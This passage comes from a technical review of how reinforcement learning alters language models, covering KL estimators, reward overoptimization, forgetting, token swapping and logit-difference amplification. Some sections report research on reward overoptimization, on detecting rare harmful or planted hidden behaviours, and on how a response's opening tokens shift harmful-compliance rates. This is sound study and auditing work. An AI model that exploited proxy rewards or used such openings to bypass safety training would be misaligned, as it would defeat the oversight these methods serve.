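That advantage disappears when training has almost eliminated something the base model used to do. For the behaviour that fell from 10% to one in a million, nearly every sample gives a $k_3$ of 0.005, while the true divergence is 0.105. The rest comes from the one sample in a million for which $k_3$ is about 100,000. With ten thousand samples, the $k_3$ estimate would probably be twenty times too small, whereas the plain average of log-ratios would be about right.

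*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured estimation errors on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The experiment used 512 prompts and repeated each estimate thousands of times. With one sample per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The paper attributes the low average of $k_3$ to numerical instability and its wide spread to negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model rarely did.

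Their own estimator keeps the sampled text but replaces the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_n D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<n}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<n})\big)$$

This estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11. It needs both models' full next-token distributions, so it can't be used with services that return only the few most likely tokens.

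An estimator can measure a divergence accurately and still push training in an unintended direction. GRPO puts $k_3$ in its loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is a biased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows that, on the model's own samples, this gradient averages to the forward-KL gradient. A GRPO log can therefore display an estimate of reverse KL while the penalty restrains forward KL. *KDRL* (2025) explains that $k_2$ has a biased value but gives the correct gradient.

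According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ estimates neither direction of KL on tokens that came from any source other than the sampling model, although it still returns a plausible non-negative number.

### When further movement stops helping

Divergence can serve as a measure of how hard a policy has been optimised. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They fitted a proxy reward model to the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the proxy, and recorded the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, with $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL, the curve was

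$$R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting value at 55 nats.

The peak's location depends on $a$ and $b$, which vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data used to train it. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later studies mostly treat the proxy as fixed and don't examine how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. There is therefore no general threshold, in nats, above which divergence becomes dangerous, although the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

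Divergence also isn't comparable between optimisation methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, improved and overoptimised at smaller divergences than reinforcement learning did. The relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so they differed mainly in how far the model diverged to reach a given proxy score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score.

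*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, which have no separate proxy reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. This extends the pattern beyond reward models, but GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, and a decline in its judgments may not match a decline in human ones.

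### Divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claimed that divergence predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Across dozens of hyperparameter settings, GRPO improved the new skill with little loss on the other benchmarks, while SFT reached similar scores on the new skill but weakened older abilities.

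Language-model runs are too expensive for testing many explanations, so they built a small substitute. A network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture. Further training on the digit task alone caused it to forget the clothing. They then compared how well different measures, all fitted with a quadratic curve, accounted for the forgetting:

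| Measure of change | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, forward KL explained less of the variation, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the estimates.

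Two interventions support the claim. In the digit task, SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The distribution that training reaches therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used.

The name "RL's Razor" refers to the paper's explanation that, among all policies that solve the new task, reinforcement learning settles near the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The paper proves this for right-or-wrong rewards by treating training as a sequence of exact projections, in which the model discards wrong samples and then fits the rest as closely as it can. In the four-answer example, this predicts that B stays twice as probable as C.

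Ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily find the solution closest to the base model. Nguyen and colleagues showed that small updates to the logits favour whichever correct answer is already more common. Following their gradient in the four-answer example until 99% of answers are right makes B about 19 times as probable as C. The reverse KL is then 0.98 nats, although 0.74 would be enough for the same accuracy. The proof therefore explains why training tends to stay fairly close to the base model, but it doesn't guarantee the closest solution.

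Later studies confirmed that models forget less with reinforcement learning, and one of them questions whether divergence explains it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and found less forgetting with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. The paper attributes the benefit to on-policy text. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training data at the start of each epoch.

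They explain this with a simulation in which the policy is a curve with one or two humps. With a single hump, imitation caused less forgetting than reward training because it stretched the hump to cover both old and new behaviour. With separate humps for old and new behaviour, reward training moved the new hump and left the old one nearly intact, while imitation took probability from the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar contrast mathematically. But its model explicitly includes the old behaviour in the target for reinforcement learning and not in the SFT data, so the result follows partly from the assumptions.

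*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that divergence from the base model explains forgetting. Its RL-tuned model had a larger forward KL from the base than its SFT model, yet retained more of its earlier abilities. The RL-tuned model also kept more of the attention heads that the base model had used for the task. But Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about divergence on the new task. The RL run also continued from the SFT model, and the experiments covered only one 3-billion-parameter model. The result is evidence against using divergence on old tasks as a proxy for forgetting, but it leaves Shenfeld and colleagues' claim mostly untested.

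Divergence on the new task is a reasonable warning sign when comparing runs of one model on one task. However, the relationship fits language models less well than it fits the digit task, which is a reason not to treat it as a law.

### Equal divergence, different changes

Two models can be equally far from the base even if one has become more accurate and the other less accurate. In the four-answer example, the policy with $\beta = 0.5$ has a reverse KL of 0.36 nats and answers correctly 86% of the time. A policy that raises the wrong answer A from 50% to 90%, and shrinks the others in proportion, has almost the same divergence but answers correctly about 9% of the time.

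Divergence also adds up over tokens, so the total can be the same for a slight change everywhere and a large change in one place. A drift in style of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a thousand tokens. Raising the probability of a single decision, such as whether to refuse, from 0.37 to 1 also adds 1 nat. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the divergence at each token.

### Small shifts over long trajectories

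Small shifts per token matter most for agents, because they add up as the agent acts, reads the result and acts again many times in one task. A shift of 0.01 nats per token would change perplexity by only about 1%, but over 50 turns of 500 tokens each it would add up to 250 nats.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured both scales on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. They first scored single actions under the base model. The RL-tuned model's actions had an average negative log-probability of 12.20 nats, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. (The paper's text describes these as per-token values, but its formula adds up all the tokens of an action. A loss of 12 nats per token would be about as bad as random guessing.)

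They then added up the log-ratio of the tuned to the base model over whole trajectories:

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_t \big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(r_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's full response at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before it. The sum reached about 228 nats for successful trajectories of the RL-tuned model and 26 for successful trajectories of the base model. A difference of 228 nats means the base model was about $10^{99}$ times less likely to write that exact trajectory.

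Differences can add up over more tokens in longer trajectories, so Zhu and colleagues also compared pairs from the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The gap was still 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, and both 95% intervals were above zero.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improved how reliably the model strings plausible actions together. Their behavioural tests are consistent with this. When both models were given the same situation, the RL-tuned model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation task. After a deliberately introduced error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

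The likelihood evidence is less clear because the two measurements cover different text. The action scores exclude the model's reasoning and the trajectory sums include it, so much of the 228 nats may come from changes in how the model writes its reasoning. The sum also applies to one exact wording, and the base model could reach the same result through many other texts. These sums are not estimates of KL either. The log-ratio can't average above zero over all text sampled from the base model at temperature 1, yet the base trajectories scored 26. Either the selection of successful trajectories or the lower temperature of 0.6 that Zhu and colleagues used for evaluation could explain this.

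### The log-ratio as an implied reward

The same log-ratio can in principle show what a model was rewarded for. For the best policy under a KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})$ equals the reward minus $\beta \log Z$. Since $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, the difference in $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})$ between two responses equals the difference in their rewards. The third column below shows this for the four-answer example. The last column shows the plain log-ratio from the unpenalised run that stopped at 99% accuracy.

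| Answer | True reward | β × log-ratio at the optimum, β = 0.5 | Log-ratio without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.68 | −4.39 |
| B | 1 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| C | 1 | 0.32 | −1.09 |
| D | 0 | −0.68 | −2.58 |

At the optimum, right and wrong answers differ by exactly 1, as they should. In the unpenalised run, C earned full reward every time the model produced it, but its log-ratio is negative because B gained probability at its expense. Someone who read the log-ratio as a reward would wrongly conclude that training had punished C.

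The diagnostic therefore assumes that training converged, that it used a reverse-KL penalty, and that the reference was one fixed model. If $\beta$ is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. A forward-KL penalty would lead to a different optimum, and the gradient of GRPO's $k_3$ term amounts to such a penalty on the model's own samples. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference between right and wrong answers would come out as 0.75.

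Gains in log-probability can't be compared between prompts, even under ideal conditions, because $Z$ changes with the prompt. If the base model already gave a correct answer a probability of 99%, that answer's log-probability can't rise by more than about 0.01 nats, however large its reward.

Zhu and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the formula on a real model. They trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the average implied reward, up to the constant, is 0.228 for the tuned model's successful trajectories and 0.026 for the base model's. Both groups earned the same reward because all their trajectories succeeded, yet the implied rewards differ by about 0.2. A different mix of tasks in the two groups could explain some of the gap, since each task has its own constant, but it is at least as likely that the run met few of the formula's conditions.

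DPO trains the implied reward directly, but the preference data constrain it only for the responses they contain. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, DPO trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose from 0.05 to 0.76. The log-ratio would give "Yes" the highest reward, although no one had expressed a preference for it. A high log-ratio is a good way to find responses that training made more likely, but any conclusion about the reward needs separate evidence.

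### Changes in the weights

Downloadable models also let researchers compare the parameters before and after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that training had changed only 5% to 30% of parameters across ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. The changed parameters were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms had far more changed parameters in common than chance would produce. This suggested that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork.

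Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update adds 0.000001 and the software rounds to the nearest available value, the weight doesn't change. A thousand such updates in the same direction would still leave it unchanged, whereas in 32-bit arithmetic they would add up to 0.001. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

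Rounding might also explain part of the overlap between runs. The gaps between bfloat16 values are narrower for smaller weights, so a small update is more likely to change them, and runs from the same base model start with the same small weights. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this or repeat all ten of the earlier models. Still, a count of unchanged parameters is poor evidence about how reinforcement learning works unless the training precision is known.

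The direction of the change is more informative than the count, but harder to summarise. The rank of a weight update is the number of independent directions in which it alters a layer's output. Both groups found that the updates were full-rank or nearly so, which means they were not confined to a few directions. One direction could still dominate, because a tiny component adds as much to the rank as a large one. Comparing the sizes of the components, called singular values, would show whether one does.

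Distance in weight space is also a weak guide to behaviour. In the digit experiment, no measure of weight change explained more than 58% of the variation in forgetting, and some large weight changes caused no forgetting. Weight differences are more useful for interventions. Researchers can add part of the difference between the tuned and base models to the base model, or copy in the tuned weights of selected layers, and then test whether the altered model shows a behaviour learned in tuning. This can locate a weight change that affects the behaviour, but researchers still have to measure the behaviour in the text the altered model writes.

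## Finding the changed decisions by swapping tokens

To see whether training changed every token slightly or a few tokens a lot, researchers run the base model and the RL-tuned model on the same text and compute the divergence between their predictions at each position. They can then test whether the changed positions matter by letting one model write and substituting the other model's token at selected points. If a few substitutions raise the base model's accuracy to the RL-tuned model's level, those token choices were enough to produce the gain. It is harder to tell what else they explain, because each substitution also changes the text that the model continues from.

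### Divergence at each position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RLVR. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. They took responses that each RL-tuned model wrote to AIME 2024 problems, ran both the base and the tuned model on every prefix, and measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the next-token distributions:

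$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL divergence can be infinite here, because sampling often drops the least likely tokens and one model may drop a token that the other keeps. JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the earlier example, where three tokens go from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the JS divergence is just over 0.10 nats. Meng and colleagues count positions above 0.1 as high-divergence.

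The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end. The same base model trained with SFT had many more high-divergence positions, spread over the whole response, so further training does not always produce sparse changes. A rejection-sampling control would help show whether the changes are sparse because of the reward or because the RL-tuned models learned from their own text.

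Listing the affected words can give a misleading picture of what RL changed. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scored existing training documents with a base model and an RL-tuned model, and highlighted words that the tuned model predicted much better. These included "Therefore", "So" and "boxed", but the evidence is a set of illustrated passages, not a count. In Meng and colleagues' data, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models almost agreed at most places where it appeared.

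Even at high-divergence positions, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The RL-tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

These rare promotions could still matter, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the promotions may contribute to better reasoning. If fewer than 17% of positions are high-divergence and training promotes a very unlikely token at 5% of those, a 3,600-token response could contain up to 30 such promotions.

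### Swapping in both directions

In forward swapping, the base model writes and the procedure samples a token from the RL-tuned model wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. In reverse swapping, the RL-tuned model writes and the base model supplies those tokens. A limit on the number of swaps shows how accuracy changes as they accumulate, with the main writer finishing each response alone. On AIME 2024, Meng and colleagues found:

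| RL-tuned model | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL-tuned | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | RL-tuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The counts exclude swaps in which both models supplied the same token. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single decision accounted for the whole gain.

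The forward result is stronger evidence than the reverse one. Random interference with a model's writing rarely improves its mathematics, so an improvement probably comes from the RL-tuned model's choices. Interference can easily make a model worse, though, so the decline in the reverse test could come from losing those choices, from the disruption of splicing in another model's words, or both. The inserted base tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, which makes crude disruption less likely but doesn't rule out a subtler kind.

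Meng and colleagues also tried using divergence during training, giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot. Average accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving more weight instead to tokens that had changed little raised it to 44.9%, so the improvement can't be credited to concentrating on the changed tokens.

### A worked example on competition problems

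Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler rule that needs no threshold. At each step, they compared the most probable token of Qwen3-4B-Base with that of the same model after GRPO training. They used the RL-tuned model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

The rule borrows a token only when training changes which token is most likely. If the base model gives "So" a probability of 51% and "Wait" 49%, and training reverses those figures, the rule borrows a token although the JS divergence is only about 0.0002. It doesn't borrow one if training raises the base model's most likely token from 51% to 99%.

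On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, borrowing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.00% to 18.44%. The RL-tuned model scored 19.32%. Zhang and colleagues express this as a recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with swaps} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{RL accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

The rate was 90.5%, with a 95% interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500 it was 106.6%. For two other pairs of models, it was 88.6% (Qwen3-8B) and 86.5% (Llama-3.2-3B).

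One rival explanation is that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likeliest responses even likelier. Power sampling tests this without training. It draws whole responses with probability proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(y)^\alpha$, here with $\alpha = 4$, by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting the result. This helps only where the base model's likeliest responses tend to be right. In the earlier example with four answers, the likeliest answer is wrong, so power sampling would raise its probability from 50% to 88% and cut the total for the two right answers from 45% to 12%.

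On MATH-500, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, about 18% of the gain from RL. On AIME, it gave no gain beyond greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Power sampling scored 13.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. On the other three years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and greedy decoding scored 11.1%.

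The sampler also handled long answers poorly. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this sampler with a limit of 8,192 tokens than against sharpening in general.

Every response written with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the RL-tuned model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of this word from that of later choices by forcing the base model to start with it:

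| Condition | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Tokens borrowed from the RL-tuned model wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL-tuned model | 19.32% | 100% |

After the same opening, the later borrowed tokens added 5.2 percentage points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). The third row shows that most of this gain came from the RL-tuned model's particular choices, not from replacing a random draw with a fixed choice. The 35% for the opening is less certain, because the base model's accuracy on these problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.61%.

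The later choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The RL-tuned model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, so Zhang and colleagues inserted the word at points where the models tended to disagree. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Opening words, pause words and the prefix "Re" together made up only 2.6%.

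The base model's uncertainty predicts well where it will differ from the tuned model. Its entropy alone identified the 10% of positions where the KL divergence was largest, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Entropy doesn't indicate which token to write at those positions.

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety than RL tuning did. In sets of sixteen responses to the same problem, the average number of different openings was 15.6 for the base model, 9.7 with borrowed tokens and 3.2 for the RL-tuned model. With 256 attempts per problem, the swapping procedure solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL-tuned model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL-tuned model was 6.1 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The interval for its lead over the base model was −0.3 to 10.7, which includes zero.

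A mixture that drew 92% of its complete responses from the RL-tuned model and the rest from the base model matched the swapping procedure's accuracy on single attempts, but solved only 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts. So the gain in accuracy doesn't require all of the loss of variety. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but swapping used more computation because it runs two models at every step. A hybrid of two models can't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model any new ability.

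### Opening words as learned cues

In other models, the opening accounts for much more of the gain. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's response and had the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by RLVR. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, which is also about the same as its RL-tuned version.

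They found these cues without using any correct answers. They used a search to list 20 likely openings, and for each one the base model wrote 16 responses to each of 30 training problems. Then they chose the opening that produced the most agreement among final answers.

Reinforcement learning made the same cues more common, raising the probability of the Olmo cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of the Qwen cue from 0.04 to 0.58. On text from the RL-tuned models, the KL divergence between the base and tuned models peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. When Wang and colleagues forced the cue during reinforcement learning, accuracy began near its final level and further training improved it only slightly.

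"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo-3-7B saw in the later part of its base training. To find out where the cues get their effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and repeated this part of the training. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data, so the word's meaning evidently has little to do with its effect.

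A cue's effect also depends on its position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an Olmo response gave accuracies of 69% to 71%. Inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraph gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% accuracy with no insertion.

The two studies disagree about how much of the RL gain an opening explains, but Wang and colleagues used larger models, mostly easier problems and a limit of nearly 32,000 tokens. Whether a cue works also depends on the base model's training. The search found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen cue did not improve code generation. Any estimate of the share of an RL gain that comes from the opening therefore applies only to the model, prompt and benchmark tested.

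### What a recovered share means

A small share of borrowed tokens can have a large effect because each one becomes part of the context for every later token. Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote 3,248 tokens per response on average. With 4% of tokens borrowed from the RL-tuned model, the average rose to 6,217, close to the RL-tuned model's 6,504. The base model still generated the other 96%, but the borrowed tokens changed what it generated.

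Suppose the first word of a solution determines which of two methods the model uses. The base model uses the better method 10% of the time. It solves 80% of problems with that method and 10% with the other, so its overall accuracy is 17%. If training raises use of the better method to 90% and changes nothing else, accuracy becomes 73%. Taking only the first word from the trained model and letting the base model write the rest recovers the entire gain. Training changed one decision, but the ability to solve the problems also depends on the mathematics that the base model produces in the later tokens.

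Recovered shares also don't divide a gain into separate causes. Two changes would each recover 100% alone if either were enough for the full gain, and nothing alone if both were necessary. Zhang and colleagues' shares of 35% for the opening and 56% for the later choices appear to add up because they measured the later choices with the opening already in place. Without "Alright", the later choices might recover more or less than 56%, and they warn against treating the shares as independent contributions.

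High recovery is partly built into the method. With a threshold of zero, forward swapping uses the RL-tuned model's token wherever the models differ, so it reproduces that model exactly. Zhang and colleagues' rule replaces the token wherever the models' most likely tokens differ, and the models mostly agree on the remaining text. The informative result is how few tokens need replacing. Many of those replacements may still have no effect, since neither study tested them one at a time.

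The evidence comes mainly from RLVR on mathematics, in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some steps in a proof can determine whether the final answer is right, but a change in tone or politeness after RLHF might consist of many small shifts in token probabilities, none of which would change the most probable token.

Work on chat tuning suggests that sparse change isn't unique to mathematics. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues' *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) and later work by Qi and colleagues found that alignment training altered only a few tokens. Wang and colleagues report Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training can concentrate its changes near the first few tokens of a response.

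Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how much those tokens can matter. The Olmo-3-7B base model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when the opening was "Okay" and a comma, but to 0.2% when it was the full stop, line breaks and "Okay" that helped the model with mathematics. A test that treated the two openings as the same word would miss this difference.

### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

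Token swapping works when the behaviour of interest is common enough to score. To look for rare behaviours, researchers can exaggerate the change that training made. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) combines the logits of the models before and after training at every step:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

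After the softmax, each token's probability is proportional to $p_{\text{after}}\,(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^\alpha$. If training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it to about 1%, and $\alpha = 2$ to about 9%. The method samples a token from the amplified distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on an RLVR run of OLMo 2 1B with a prompt that asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before RLVR and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. When the run was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 samples, but amplified sampling produced it in 1 of 25.

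The method also worked on a model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Harmful answers to an unrelated question rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. The birthday example, a mild harm on a single prompt, shows that amplification can detect a change before it becomes visible, but not how often it raises false alarms.

High amplification strengths can produce false alarms. Goodfire used $\alpha = 20$ for the early RLVR checkpoint, because the logits had barely moved, and 0.3 for the medical model. At $\alpha = 20$, a token that training had raised from one in two million to one in a million would get a probability of about 50%. The change is real but has almost no effect on the model's ordinary behaviour. Goodfire therefore presents amplification as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Amplifying a matched SFT control in the same way would help show which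 findings are specific to the reward.

Other work uses the same logit differences:

- *Diff Mining* looks for tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely, and finds traces of the training objective even on unrelated text.
- *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the differences to expose behaviours that researchers deliberately planted.
- Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes logit-difference amplification among its interpretability investigations, so at least one large developer has applied it to a released model.

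Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, turn amplification into an estimate of frequency. They start with a fine-tuned model that rarely fails and reverse the change that fine-tuning made:

1. They move the logits back through the base model's and beyond, until the failure becomes common. On their scale the fine-tuned model is at $\alpha = -1$ and the base model at 0.
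2. They choose a strength $\alpha^*$ from the KL divergence to the base model, which requires no labelled responses.
3. They sample one batch at that strength, label the failures, and estimate both the failure rate $P_*$ and the slope $s$ of its logarithm. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing responses change with $\alpha$.
4. They extrapolate to the original model with $P(\alpha) = P_*\, e^{(\alpha - \alpha^*)\,s}$.

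In the main example, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At $\alpha^* = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that point, so a slope of 1.5 would imply a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. The estimate is sensitive to the slope, since a slope of 1.7 would imply about 1 in 100,000.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The estimates used up to about 1,000 labelled responses, whereas direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. The fine-tuned model in the main example learned from samples of secure code, not from reward, so anyone applying the method to an RL-tuned model should first check it on a failure common enough to count directly.

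## What sampled behaviour and ratings can and cannot show

Most claims about reinforcement learning rest on text the models wrote, which researchers score against an answer key or ask people to rate. These tests don't require access to a model's probabilities, so they also work on closed models, and they measure the output users will get. But a score depends on the prompt, the required answer format, the number of attempts and the judge as well as on the model, so a gain can come from a change in any of them.

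### Accuracy before and after training

A program that grades mathematics usually looks for the final answer in one fixed place, such as inside a box. Suppose a base model solves 60% of problems but boxes only 70% of its answers, at the same rate for right and wrong ones, so it scores 42%. If reinforcement learning only teaches it to box every answer, its score rises to 60%, although it solves no more problems than before.

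Researchers can measure how much of a gain comes from formatting by regrading the same responses with a lenient program that accepts the answer anywhere in the response. Mehta and Chen (2026) did this in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained an Nvidia model separately on five datasets built by their employer, Surge AI. On a benchmark of questions about charts, the gain was 7.35 percentage points with the strict grader and 6.45 with the lenient one, so formatting accounted for 0.9 points.

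They ran the models before and after training on the same tasks with the same settings. For each task they took the difference between the two models' average results, then resampled the tasks 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the mean difference. Comparing the models task by task removes the noise from some tasks being harder than others, but not the influence of the harness, the software that runs an agent's commands and returns the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the coding model gained 6.3 points (interval 2.4 to 10.6) in a harness it had trained with and 1.6 points (−2.2 to 5.4) in another. The intervals overlap, so the true gains may differ by less than 4.7 points. The difference is clearer for the chart model, which gained 11.2 points on one benchmark with the tools from its training and 0.2 without them.

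Prompt templates can also inflate a measured gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two Qwen2.5 base models were much less accurate when prompted with Qwen's official chat template, so a training run that uses the template starts from an artificially low score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who questioned the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a tuned model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, since this requires no training.

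### Rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an RLVR gain depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the rule for assigning rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
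| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier samples | 27.1 |
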